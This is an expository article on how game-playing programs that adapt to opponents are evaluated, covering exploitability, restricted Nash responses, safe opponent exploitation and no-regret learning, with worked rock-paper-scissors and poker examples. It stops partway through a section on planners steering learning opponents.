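# Why game opponents that adapt to a player are hard to evaluate, and what this means for AI systems that adapt to their users

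## Adaptive opponents and the quantities used to judge them

An adaptive opponent is a player, usually a computer program, that changes how it plays in response to the player it faces. For example, a poker program might start bluffing more against someone who folds too often, and a rock-paper-scissors program might count its opponent's throws and play to beat the most common one. Such programs are hard to evaluate because their strength depends on who plays them, for how long, and whether that player is also adapting. Part of the same difficulty arises with AI assistants that personalise their replies using stored or inferred facts about a user, although a user is not an opponent and a conversation has no agreed score.

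Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory, and rock-paper-scissors is enough to introduce nearly all of it.

### Strategies, best responses and equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Rock-paper-scissors is such a game if a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A strategy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. A single round of rock-paper-scissors has one situation, so a strategy for it consists of three probabilities. A poker strategy needs probabilities for every combination of cards and bets the player might see. The best response to a strategy is the strategy that earns the most against it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

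In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each throw a third of the time. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the six-player poker program Pluribus, point out that a player who does this will tie on average, whatever the opponent does. The game value is the average payoff a player can guarantee against any opponent. Here it is zero, because the rules treat both players alike.

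*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) assembles a test set of 43 tournament programs, one of which plays 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors. Against this program, always playing rock wins 60% of rounds and loses 20%, for an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 a round. No other strategy earns more, so rock is the best response. But an opponent who noticed the constant rock and switched to paper would then win 1 a round.

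| Strategy | Average payoff against the 20/20/60 player | Average payoff against its own best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | +0.4 | −1 |
| Always scissors | 0 | −1 |
| Always paper | −0.4 | −1 |
| Each throw a third of the time | 0 | 0 |

The two columns correspond to the two quantities on which most of the research turns. Exploitability is how much more than the game value a best-responding opponent can win from a strategy. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, use the standard formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

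$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma) = \max_{\tau}\, u_{\text{opp}}(\sigma, \tau) - v_{\text{opp}}$$

where σ is the strategy under test, τ ranges over everything the opponent could play, $u_{\text{opp}}$ is the opponent's average payoff and $v_{\text{opp}}$ is the game value to the opponent. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) gives the same quantity from the other side of the table, as the game value minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. Exploitation gain is how much more than the game value an agent wins from a particular flawed opponent:

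$$\text{gain}(\sigma, \tau) = u(\sigma, \tau) - v$$

Always playing rock has a gain of 0.4 against the 20/20/60 player and an exploitability of 1. The 20/20/60 player has an exploitability of 0.4. The equal mix has a gain of zero against that player and an exploitability of zero.

Some papers report exploitability per player and others add the two players' figures, so one paper's figure can be double another's for the same program.

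In richer games, an equilibrium player does profit from some mistakes without adapting. *Student of Games* (2021) describes equilibrium play as "perfect defence", which can win if the opponent errs. But the winnings may be slight. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) tested an adaptive program in Leduc hold'em, a six-card poker game small enough for exact calculation. One constructed opponent raised so wildly that a best response would win about 1.26 big blinds a hand from it (the big blind is poker's usual unit of stakes). The equilibrium strategy won only 0.018, while the adaptive program won 0.839.

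### A strategy and an update rule

The definitions so far apply to a strategy. An adaptive agent is an update rule, a procedure that turns the agent's observations into its next strategy. Many adaptive agents keep an explicit opponent model, an estimate of how the opponent plays, and respond to it.

The difference matters when measuring exploitability. Suppose the program that counts throws and plays to beat the most common one has watched the 20/20/60 player for a hundred rounds and counted 20 rocks, 20 papers and 60 scissors. It now plays rock. A tester who takes a frozen copy, a version held fixed during the test, will find that paper beats it every time and report an exploitability of 1. A tester who froze it before the first round, when it had nothing to count and threw at random, would report 0. Both results are correct for the frozen copies, but neither describes how the program behaves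 when it keeps adapting. Left running, it would lose to constant paper for about forty rounds, until papers overtook scissors in its count, and would then switch to scissors and win every round. Those forty lost points would roughly cancel the 0.4 a round it had been earning. An opponent who knew the rule could do far more damage by changing throw each time the program was about to switch.

Testers still have a good reason to freeze an opponent's strategy. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) note in *Approximate Exploitability* that fixing one player's strategy turns the game into a single-agent problem, so standard reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) can search for the best response. This simplification no longer applies if the opponent keeps learning.

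Testing the opponent without freezing it has a different problem, because the opponent learns from the test. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (Lyu and Xu, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of eight, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The opponent opens by taking two, after which the player can win only if the opponent's next reply is an error. Each game starts with a full pile, but the opponent keeps what it has learned and errs less often at a position each time it encounters that position. A line of play that has won most of its practice games may therefore be a poor choice for the next one.

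More practice does not solve this problem. Lyu and Xu compare an opponent that a given strategy beats with a constant probability and one that behaves identically for some number of games and then repairs its weakness. Results before the repair have the same distribution for both opponents, so the player cannot tell them apart from those games, however many there are. They prove that if the player decides when to stop practising from the observed history alone, no procedure can both reliably find a good strategy and rarely pick one that no longer works, because the opponent sees the same history and can time its repair to match. The player therefore has to use some private randomness in deciding when to stop. Even then, cutting the tolerated error from 5% to 0.5% multiplies the number of games needed by about ten, whereas the number would less than double for an opponent known never to change.

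They also replayed 21 recorded matches between people and a rock-paper-scissors bot, with their procedure taking over the human side from round 100. The bot tracks how often a player repeats the last throw, switches to the throw that beats it, or switches to the throw that loses to it, then plays against the most frequent habit. The procedure picked a habit that still met a 55% win target in 8.8% of replays when it had 80 further rounds, but in only 1.6% when it had 200. Part of the drop comes from how the procedure divides up its rounds, since its first screening stage took 32 rounds instead of 2. But the longer screening also involves the mechanism at issue, because the bot was learning throughout it.

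If a game is small enough, researchers can check every strategy an agent adopts instead of one snapshot. Li and Huang's poker agent revises its strategy only at set points between hands, and computes the exploitability of each candidate strategy before playing it, as part of a scheme for limiting losses.

### When the adapting happens

Programs that people call adaptive differ in how long they remember, and a result means something different in each case.

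Some agents adapt within a match. The rock-paper-scissors programs in the Lanctot collection receive the full record of the current 1,000-round match but nothing that would identify the rival, so they start each match from scratch. StratFormer similarly keeps running totals of how often the opponent folds, calls and raises. Its network stays fixed during play, and only the totals it receives change. The length of the match affects how well such agents score, because they spend the early rounds learning how the opponent plays.

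Others carry what they learn from one match or session to the next. Libratus, the two-player poker program described by Brown and Sandholm (2017), played four professionals over 20 days. Each night it computed better replies to bet sizes that the professionals had used heavily and that it handled only approximately, and it added the replies finished by morning to its strategy. Brown and Sandholm write that "to a first approximation" Libratus did not exploit its opponents. It used their bets to find gaps in its own play, and the repairs would have worked against anyone. The professionals still faced a somewhat different program on the last day than on the first, so a win rate for the whole match is an average over all the versions.

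Pluribus adapted only in training, when it learned by playing copies of itself. Against people it used, in Brown and Sandholm's words, "a fixed strategy that does not adapt to the observed tendencies of the opponents". It searched for better moves during a hand, but it chose them based on the state of the game, not on who its opponents were.

### Average results, worst cases and people

It is easy to confuse how well a program does on average against a stated set of opponents, how badly it can lose, and how well it does against people. A good result on one is weak evidence about the other two.

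An agent's population return is its average result against a stated set of opponents, so it depends on which opponents are in the set. StratFormer won 0.106 big blinds a hand more than the equilibrium strategy, averaged over twelve constructed opponents, but a different twelve could have made it look excellent or useless. Nearly two thirds of the total gain came from the one wild raiser mentioned above. Over the other eleven, the average gain was about 0.04, and against several mildly flawed opponents the program did worse than equilibrium play would have done.

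A good average score also doesn't show that the agent understood its opponent. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play repeated hide-and-seek against simulated opponents with known update rules, and scored their winnings separately from their predictions. Training a small model on examples of good play raised its winnings against an opponent that itself models a learner. But when the trained model predicted that kind of opponent's next move in recorded matches, it still did worse than a constant guess of 50% (a mean squared error of 0.131 against 0.052). The comparison used only six short matches, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but winning without an accurate model of the opponent is a real possibility.

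Exploitability is how much an agent can lose in the worst case, and the usual mistake in measuring it is to test against the wrong opponent. Caen and colleagues judge StratFormer's safety by its results against an equilibrium player, to which it lost about 0.05 big blinds a hand. An equilibrium player does not look for weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, it ties on average even with someone who always throws rock, the most exploitable kind of player. A small loss to an equilibrium player therefore does not show how much StratFormer could lose to an opponent that targets its weaknesses.

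Improving one measure can worsen another. When the Libratus team removed actions that the program rarely took, it did better against programs that do not adjust, but its play also became more predictable and so more exploitable. The team left that step out of the later betting rounds in the full version. Exploitability alone also ranks players badly. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with one hidden losing line and a program that always resigns both have the maximum exploitability, because a best response beats both every time. Lanctot and colleagues conclude that a good agent needs both a high return and resistance to attack, and that neither measure is generally enough alone.

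Results against people are a different kind of measure. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losing, and for Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm set the goal of consistently beating human opponents, including elite professionals. That goal is reasonable, but it has to be tested by playing matches. A match samples a few people for a limited time, and they may be learning as they play. Even if the program wins, the match can't establish that a cleverer or more patient person would also lose.

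### What "fair" and "safe" mean

A ranking is fair here if it does not depend on arbitrary choices of opponent or conditions. In a pool of one player that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, each has an average score of zero. Adding a second scissors player raises rock's average over all four members to 0.25 and lowers paper's to −0.25, though neither player has changed. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) showed in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that the Elo ratings familiar from chess have this defect, so adding copies of an opponent that an agent beats raises the agent's rating. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) call the remedy clone invariance, which means that adding a copy of a strategy leaves every rating unchanged. This is a minimum requirement, because it removes the effect of duplicates but leaves open which distinct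 opponents belong in the pool. For adaptive agents, it also leaves open how long matches last and whether memory carries over between them.

"Safe" has a technical sense and an ordinary one. The technical sense concerns the agent's own losses. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, call a strategy ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε, which makes the 20/20/60 player 0.4-safe. The corresponding requirement for an adaptive agent is that it should never lose more than a stated amount on average by adapting, whoever the opponent is. In the ordinary sense, a safe agent does not harm the people it adapts to. A poker program could fully meet the technical standard and still take all the money of every weak player it met, because in a zero-sum game its gain is their loss.

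Evidence on adaptive game opponents comes from proofs, exact calculations in small games, attackers trained against a particular program, tournaments, and matches with people. For AI assistants, it comes from tests with simulated users and studies of real ones.

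## Proofs about adapting to an opponent with a limit on losses

An agent that leaves equilibrium to profit from one opponent's mistake can be exploited by other opponents. Suppose an agent faces the 20/20/60 player, who throws scissors too often. The agent plays rock with probability w and otherwise picks from the equal mix. Against this player, rock earns 0.4 a round on average and the equal mix earns nothing, so the agent's exploitation gain is 0.4w. An opponent who always throws paper wins 1 a round against rock and breaks even on average against the equal mix, so the agent's exploitability is w. Increasing the gain by 0.1 therefore increases exploitability by 0.25.

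*Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) treats this coin flip between best response and equilibrium as the baseline that a cleverer method should beat. The coin flip is easy to beat even in rock-paper-scissors. The table compares it with a strategy that never plays paper.

| Rock / paper / scissors | Gain against the 20/20/60 player | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
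| 5/9, 2/9, 2/9 (coin flip with w = 1/3) | 0.133 | 0.333 |
| 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 0.267 | 0.333 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

The strategy without paper gains twice as much as the coin flip for the same exploitability. Paper is the only throw that loses to this player on average, so the extra rock should replace paper. The coin flip replaces paper and scissors equally, even though scissors protect the agent against an opponent who switches to paper.

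No strategy gains more per unit of exploitability than the one without paper. If the agent throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, q and s, its gain is 0.4(r − q), or 0.4[(r − s) + (s − q)]. An opponent who always throws paper wins r − s, and one who always throws rock wins s − q. Neither amount can be more than the exploitability, so the gain is at most 0.8 times the exploitability. The strategy without paper reaches that bound. Moving from there to constant rock adds only 0.2 of gain per unit of added exploitability.

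Some games, such as matching pennies, leave no room for this kind of improvement. Each player has only two actions, showing heads or tails, so the agent has no third action to adjust. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) considers an agent with an unreliable belief about which side the opponent will show. It proves that if the agent falls short of the best response by at most 1 − λ when the belief is right, it falls short by at least 1 + λ when the belief is wrong. With λ = 0, the agent ignores its belief and falls short by 1 either way. With λ = 1, it trusts the belief completely and falls short by 0 if the belief is right and by 2 if it is wrong.

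### Being taught and exploited

The danger is greater when the opponent created the apparent flaw on purpose. The opponent plays badly until the agent adjusts, then punishes the adjustment. In *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011) call this the "get-taught-and-exploited problem", a term from Sandholm's 2007 work.

In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can bait an agent while losing few points. If it feigns a 20/20/60 mix of rock, paper and scissors for five rounds against an agent that always throws rock, it loses 2 points on average. It wins them back with two rounds of paper, then profits from each further round of paper until the agent reacts. Against the strategy without paper, the opponent loses about 1.33 points over the same five rounds and needs four rounds of punishing the agent to recover them. An agent that exploits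 less greedily is therefore less rewarding to deceive. It can still lose to the trick, but more slowly, at a rate its designer can calculate beforehand.

### Restricted Nash response

The strategy without paper came from working through one small game by hand. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) gave a general method for finding such strategies. Their motivating case is an agent that faces a new version of a program it has already studied. The agent might assume that the new version will play 75% of hands as before, and guard against any play in the other 25%.

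The method starts with an opponent model and a number p between 0 and 1. Before each hand, a random draw that the agent can't see decides whether the opponent must follow the model, with probability p, or can play any strategy. Solving this modified game for an equilibrium gives the agent a strategy that Johanson and colleagues call a restricted Nash response. With p at 0, the method returns an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and with p at 1, it returns a best response to the model.

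Since a free opponent will choose whatever hurts the agent most, the agent is in effect maximising

$$p \cdot \text{gain}(\sigma, m) - (1-p)\cdot \text{exploitability}(\sigma)$$

where σ is the agent's strategy and m is the model. In other words, p sets a price. The agent accepts more exploitability as long as each unit brings at least (1 − p)/p of gain. At p = 0.75 the price is one third. Against the 20/20/60 player, the first stretch away from equilibrium brings 0.8 per unit and the rest brings 0.2, so the agent stops at two-thirds rock and one-third scissors. Below p = 5/9 it stays at the equal mix, and above p = 5/6 it always throws rock.

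Johanson and colleagues prove that every restricted Nash response is the best strategy available at its own level of exploitability, provided the model of the opponent is right. Call that level ε, and suppose some rival strategy with exploitability of at most ε earned more against the model. In the modified game, the rival would do better whenever the opponent follows the model. It would do no worse when the opponent plays freely, because a free opponent already takes the full ε from the original strategy and cannot take more than ε from the rival. The rival would therefore do better overall, which is impossible because the original strategy is a best response in that game.

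The designer chooses p, though, and learns ε only after solving the game. In rock-paper-scissors, a small change in p around 5/9 moves exploitability from 0 to 1/3. A designer who wants a limit of 0.2 has to set p to exactly 5/9, where all the strategies between those two extremes are equally good, and pick one with an exploitability of 0.2. In poker, exploitability changes in smaller steps, so the designer can try several values of p and keep the one whose exploitability is acceptable.

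The poker experiments in the same paper show how much a player gives up in winnings by limiting its possible losses. Johanson and colleagues used two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed. The full game has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, so they solved a simplified version with about 6 billion states, which treats similar hands as identical, and played the resulting strategies in the full game. They built models of seven programs, typically from five million observed hands each. For each program, they computed a best response to the model and a restricted response, with p chosen to keep exploitability near 100 millibets a hand. A millibet is a thousandth of the smaller bet size, and a player who folds every hand loses 750 millibets a hand.

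One of the seven, A60, was a failed attempt at an exploitative program and had enormous weaknesses.

| Strategy | Won from A60 | Worst result against the others | Average over all eight opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the A60 model | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Restricted response to the A60 model | 582 | −45 | 78 |
| Approximate equilibrium | 93 | 0 | 56 |

All figures are in millibets a hand. The eighth opponent is the approximate equilibrium strategy itself. The restricted response gave up nearly three quarters of the profit from A60 but avoided almost all the damage against the other opponents. Its average over all eight opponents is higher than the equilibrium strategy's only because A60 is in the pool. Over the other seven, it averaged about 7, while the equilibrium strategy averaged about 51. A limit on losses keeps a wrong model of the opponent from being ruinous, but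 the agent may still have done better without a model.

A restricted response can still do well when the model of the opponent is only slightly wrong. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, differed only in how long the equilibrium computation behind them had run. Against S1239, a best response to S1399 won 75 millibets a hand, while the best response built for S1239 won 106. The restricted response to S1399 won 105 against S1239, and the one built for S1239 won 111. The restricted responses relied on weaknesses that the two programs shared.

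Johanson and colleagues also built an adaptive player, which chose among four ready-made counter-strategies according to how well each was doing during a 1,000-hand match. They tested it against two competition programs that they had not used in designing it. The adaptive player won more than the equilibrium strategy did when the four were restricted responses, but it did poorly when they were best responses. Two programs are a small sample. The limit of 100 millibets applies to the simplified game, so an opponent that uses distinctions the simplification removed might win more.

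### Trusting the model only where there is data

Using a single value of p means placing the same confidence in every part of the model. But a model built from observed hands is usually accurate near the start of a hand, where every hand adds data, and inaccurate for decisions that come up rarely.

Johanson and Bowling tested restricted responses against an opponent called Orange, which was overly aggressive but close to equilibrium. No counter-strategy in the same simplified game could win more than 28 millibets a hand from it. With a model built from a million observed hands, raising p improved the restricted response's results against the model but worsened them against Orange itself. With fewer than 100,000 hands, raising p made the agent more exploitable and less profitable. The source of the hands also mattered, because Orange playing against itself never reached large parts of the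 game, and there the model assumed by default that Orange would always call.

Their remedy, the data-biased response, gives each decision its own p. Where the agent has never seen the opponent act, p is zero, so the imagined opponent can take any action and the agent prepares for the worst. As observations accumulate, p rises towards a cap. In one version, it rises evenly over the first ten observations. In another, it equals the cap multiplied by n/(s + n), where n is the number of observations and s is a constant. With s = 1, p is half the cap after one observation and nine tenths of it after nine.

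The versions that built up trust over several observations did not overfit to the model of Orange, even with the cap at 1. The version that gave full trust after one observation did overfit, so the crude default was only part of the cause. With 100 or 1,000 observed hands, the ten-observation version gained very little over equilibrium play. But as long as the cap stayed below 1, it also became only slightly more exploitable, which is how an agent that has learned almost nothing should behave.

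Ganzfried and Sandholm's 2011 program fills gaps in its model of the opponent by adding a fixed number of imaginary hands, played at equilibrium frequencies, to the hands it has observed. It then plays a best response to that model. The added hands make the estimate more sensible when data are scarce, but they don't limit the program's losses. In rock-paper-scissors, the starting model would be the equal mix, and every strategy is a best response to the equal mix, even always playing rock, which loses every round to an opponent who plays paper.

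More data doesn't solve the taught-and-exploited problem either. More observations give the agent a more precise estimate of past behaviour, but a patient deceiver will supply as many as the agent needs. The cap on losses is then the only protection left. Even when an opponent is honest and has a fixed strategy, modelling can go wrong in games with hidden information. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) showed that existing methods do not guarantee that the model approaches the opponent's true strategy, however long the two play.

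### Gifts, and winnings that came from luck

Restricted and data-biased responses limit how much a single strategy can lose. In a repeated game, an agent might instead risk what it has won earlier.

In 2011, Ganzfried and Sandholm considered the obvious way to limit losses while adapting, which is to risk only what the agent has already won. An agent that does this can still lose on average. Suppose it has won $50 in the first 50 rounds of a 100-round game whose value is zero, and for the remaining 50 rounds it plays strategies that can lose at most $1 a round on average. If the opponent has been playing an equilibrium strategy all along, the $50 was luck. Deviating from equilibrium can then make the agent's expected result over the whole match negative, because its lucky winnings are offset by losses in other matches, where it has no winnings to risk.

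Luck of this kind is common. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move with equal probability will be six or more points ahead after 50 rounds about one time in six, whatever the opponent does.

They concluded that no agent can deviate from equilibrium to exploit an opponent and still guarantee the game value in expectation. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, overturned their own claim. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe the result and build on it. The agent keeps a running account of what the opponent has given away, with the agent's own luck taken out. In a game without hidden information, the account changes after each round t by

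$$k_{t+1} = k_t + u(\sigma_t, a_t) - v$$

where σ_t is the strategy the agent used, a_t is the action the opponent actually took, u is the agent's average payoff from that combination and v is the game value. The account starts at zero, and the agent may use a strategy only if its exploitability is no more than the current balance.

That rule guarantees the game value. A strategy can fall short of v by at most its exploitability, so the balance never drops below zero. The expected final balance equals the agent's expected total winnings minus v for every round played. Since the balance is never negative, the agent's expected winnings average at least v a round. In poker, the agent must also account for what the opponent would have done with other cards, so it calculates the balance by assuming the opponent would have done whatever was worst for the agent, given the action and cards the agent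 saw.

While the agent is playing an equilibrium strategy, its balance can rise above zero only through what Ganzfried and Sandholm call a gift. As Jeary and Turrini describe it, an opponent's strategy is a gift if the agent has at least one equilibrium strategy against which the opponent's strategy is not a best response. In other words, a gift is a mistake that lowers the opponent's expected payoff even against an agent that isn't trying to exploit it.

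Plain rock-paper-scissors has no gifts. Its only equilibrium strategy is to choose each throw with equal probability. Every strategy ties with this equal mix on average, so every strategy is a best response to it. The balance therefore stays at zero, even against the 20/20/60 player, and the agent can never safely deviate from the equal mix.

No other way of tracking gains and losses would let the agent leave the equal mix without risking an expected loss. Any rule that sometimes leaves the equal mix must do so for the first time after some particular run of throws. An opponent who knows the rule can play towards that run without an expected loss, because the agent is still using the equal mix. If that run occurs, the opponent can exploit the deviation to win something on average, then play the equal mix for the rest of the match. The agent's expected total is therefore below zero, so the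 2011 claim was correct for this game.

The answer changes if the opponent may also forfeit a round and give the agent a point. Against the equal mix, forfeiting loses 1 while any throw breaks even, so a forfeit is a gift and raises the balance to 1. The agent may then play constant rock, which has an exploitability of 1. Each time the opponent throws scissors, the balance rises by 1, and each time the opponent throws paper, it falls by 1. If it reaches zero, the agent has to return to the equal mix. An opponent who otherwise plays 20/20/60 throws scissors three times as often as paper, so the balance has only a one-in-three chance of ever getting back to zero. A single forfeit therefore gives the agent a two-in-three chance of exploiting the scissors habit for as long as the match lasts.

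A designer willing to risk a small fixed number of points can get the same effect without waiting for a gift. If the balance starts at 5 in plain rock-paper-scissors, the worst opponent can take 5 points in expectation over the match, or 0.005 a round over 1,000 rounds. Against the 20/20/60 player, an agent that always throws rock would have less than half a per cent chance of ever using up the balance. A strict guarantee of the game value therefore rules out this kind of exploitation, while a very slightly weaker guarantee allows it.

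Other methods use this slack differently. Jeary and Turrini describe a 2004 method by McCracken and Bowling that adds a shrinking amount each round to what the player can risk losing. The average addition goes to zero, so the method is safe in an endless match, but it has no strict guarantee in a finite one. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) combines equilibrium play with a learning rule that keeps regret low. Regret is the gap between what a learner earned and what the best single fixed action would have earned. The combination provably exploits weak strategies in repeated zero-sum games with "essentially no expected risk".

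### Three baselines for "safe"

Losses must be measured from a baseline before they can be limited. The strictest baseline is the game value, which Ganzfried and Sandholm used. Measuring losses against it requires an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for large games such as two-player no-limit hold'em, with its roughly 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Programs for such games start from a blueprint, an approximate equilibrium strategy computed in advance, which a perfect opponent could beat even before the program adapts.

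Jeary and Turrini therefore redefine v as the average payoff the blueprint would earn against the opponent best suited to beating it. An agent that meets this standard, which they call prime-safety, will on average do at least as well over a match as the blueprint would against that opponent.

*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also starts from the blueprint but applies the test to each strategy separately. Its condition, called adaptation safety, is that no strategy the agent adopts may be more exploitable than the blueprint, regardless of any luck or gifts earlier in the match.

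In Ge and colleagues' own example, an agent passes their test without meeting the game-value standard, because an opponent can still push it below the game value. The blueprint for rock-paper-scissors plays rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time. An opponent who always plays scissors wins an average of 0.25 points a round from it. The agent adapts by playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, which wins 0.25 a round from the same opponent. Its result has improved by half a point a round, but its exploitability hasn't changed, because an opponent who always plays paper would now win 0.25 a round from it.

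Jeary and Turrini's account would let an agent with that blueprint go further. The blueprint's worst case is −0.25 per round, and it breaks even against paper, so each paper the opponent throws adds 0.25 to the balance. After three papers the balance is 0.75, enough to cover one round of constant rock, whose worst case of −1 is 0.75 below the blueprint's. If the opponent then throws paper again, the agent's expected total over the four rounds is −1, the same as the blueprint's worst case over four rounds. In the fourth round, however, the agent is four times as exploitable as its blueprint.

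| Agent | Game value, over the match | Blueprint's worst case, over the match | Each strategy no more exploitable than the blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed blueprint, then a half rock, a quarter paper, a quarter scissors | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Flawed blueprint, then one round of constant rock after three papers | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Equal mix, then one round of constant rock after a forfeit | Passes | Passes | Fails |

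The agent in the last row meets the standard that sounds strictest but fails the one that sounds most lenient. The standards differ in the level they protect and in whether an agent may carry credit from one round to the next, so calling an agent "safe" tells readers little unless the designer specifies both.

Measuring losses relative to the blueprint's worst case also makes the limit easier to meet when the blueprint is bad. If the blueprint always plays rock, its worst case is already the worst result in the game, so any adaptation counts as safe. These tests show whether adapting made the worst case worse, which is useful to someone who was going to deploy the blueprint anyway, but they don't show that the resulting agent is hard to beat.

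A designer can also let each strategy's worst case fall below the blueprint's guarantee by up to a stated amount. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies this limit to every strategy, including those the agent uses only to gather information. Li and Huang's poker agent likewise checks each strategy before playing it. The allowed losses add up over a match. An allowance of 0.005 a round for 1,000 rounds permits the same total loss as the 5-point starting balance, but it would not let the agent play constant rock for even one round.

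### What the proofs assume

All these guarantees are for two-player zero-sum games. With more players, the game value is not available as a baseline. Jeary and Turrini suggest that their baseline would carry over, since any fixed strategy still has a worst case. But that worst case may involve all the other players combining against the agent, so the limit on losses might give little protection.

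The worst-case opponent is less realistic in games that are not zero-sum. In poker, which is zero-sum, whatever hurts the agent most also benefits the opponent most, so the agent has good reason to prepare for it. In a game that is not zero-sum, an opponent might have to hurt itself to do the agent the most damage, and an agent that guards against this may pass up gains needlessly.

The guarantees concern expected results, but the results of actual matches vary widely. Johanson and Bowling put the standard deviation of a single hand of limit hold'em at about 6,000 millibets. Over 1,000 hands, luck therefore moves the average by about 190 millibets a hand in a typical match, nearly twice the 100-millibet limit in the 2007 experiments. An agent that respects its limit could still lose by much more in a match, and a result within the limit is also weak evidence that the agent respects it. Checking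 requires calculating the agent's exploitability or searching for an opponent who can win more than the limit allows.

The limit on losses holds even against an opponent who manipulates what the agent learns over many rounds, provided the calculations behind the limit are exact. However, such an opponent can still keep the agent from earning anything more than the limit guarantees.

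## Proofs that a learning opponent can be steered

Most learning programs have no exact limit on their losses. An opponent who knows how such a program updates can choose each move partly for its effect on the program's later moves. This opponent is called the planner, and the program is called the learner.

The rock-paper-scissors bot from the first section plays to beat its opponent's most frequent past throw. In this version, if throws tie for most frequent, the bot counts whichever comes first in the order rock, paper, scissors as the most frequent. All three tie at zero before the first round, so the bot opens with paper to beat rock. A planner who knows the rule can compute the bot's next throw and beat it.

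| Round | Planner's past rocks / papers / scissors | Throw the bot plays to beat | Bot | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 | Rock (tie) | Paper | Scissors |
| 2 | 0 / 0 / 1 | Scissors | Rock | Paper |
| 3 | 0 / 1 / 1 | Paper (tie) | Scissors | Rock |
| 4 | 1 / 1 / 1 | Rock (tie) | Paper | Scissors |
| 5 | 1 / 1 / 2 | Scissors | Rock | Paper |
| 6 | 1 / 2 / 2 | Paper (tie) | Scissors | Rock |

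The bot loses all six rounds. The counts are then equal again, so the planner can repeat the cycle until the match ends. The planner uses each throw exactly a third of the time, so its overall frequencies match those of equilibrium play.

### What a no-regret guarantee promises

Regret, as the previous section noted, compares a learner with the best single fixed action. Over T rounds,

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \max_{b} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_L(a_t, b) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_L(a_t, b_t)$$

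where $a_t$ is the opponent's action in round t, $b_t$ is the learner's action and $u_L$ is the learner's payoff. The bot scored −6 in the six rounds above. Any fixed throw would have scored 0, since the planner used each throw twice, so the bot's regret is 6.

A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does, although its total regret may keep growing. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a short proof that no deterministic rule can achieve this. An opponent that can predict the learner's action can make that action fail in every round, while some fixed action would have done well at least half the time.

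No-regret learners therefore randomise. A standard one, called Hedge or multiplicative weights, plays action b with probability proportional to $e^{\eta S_b}$, where $S_b$ is the total that b would have earned so far and η is the step size. With a very large η, Hedge almost always plays the action with the highest total, while with a small η it shifts its probabilities slowly.

Hartline's bound on Hedge's average regret is $2h\sqrt{\ln k / T}$ a round over T rounds, for k actions and payoffs with a range of h. In rock-paper-scissors, the bound is 0.13 a round over 1,000 rounds, or about 133 points in total. It falls to 0.005 a round, the loss allowed by the five-point starting balance in the previous section, only after about 700,000 rounds. Actual losses may be much smaller, but we can learn little about a match of ordinary length from the guarantee alone.

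The definition of regret also holds the opponent's moves fixed. It compares the bot's score with what throwing paper every round would have earned against the moves the planner actually made, even though the planner would have responded to constant paper with constant scissors.

### How much a planner can win in a zero-sum game

In a zero-sum game, the learner's regret limits the planner's winnings. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *On the Exploitability of FTRL Dynamics*, start from the bound

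$$T v \;\le\; R_T \;\le\; T v + \text{Regret}(T)$$

where v is the game value to the planner and $R_T$ is the total that a planner who knows the rule can earn. The planner can secure the lower amount by playing an equilibrium strategy throughout. The upper limit holds because, whatever mix of moves the planner uses over the match, some fixed action would have held it to v a round or less. The learner does worse than its best fixed action by no more than its regret, and the planner gains whatever the learner loses.

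*Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) turns the upper limit into an exact equation:

$$R_T - Tv = \text{Regret}(T) - T(v - w)$$

Here $R_T$ is what the planner earned, and $w$ is the worst-case payoff of the planner's average mix of moves. The planner's surplus equals the learner's regret only if that average mix is an equilibrium mix. In the six-round example it is, so the order of the planner's throws earns it a surplus of 6, equal to the bot's regret.

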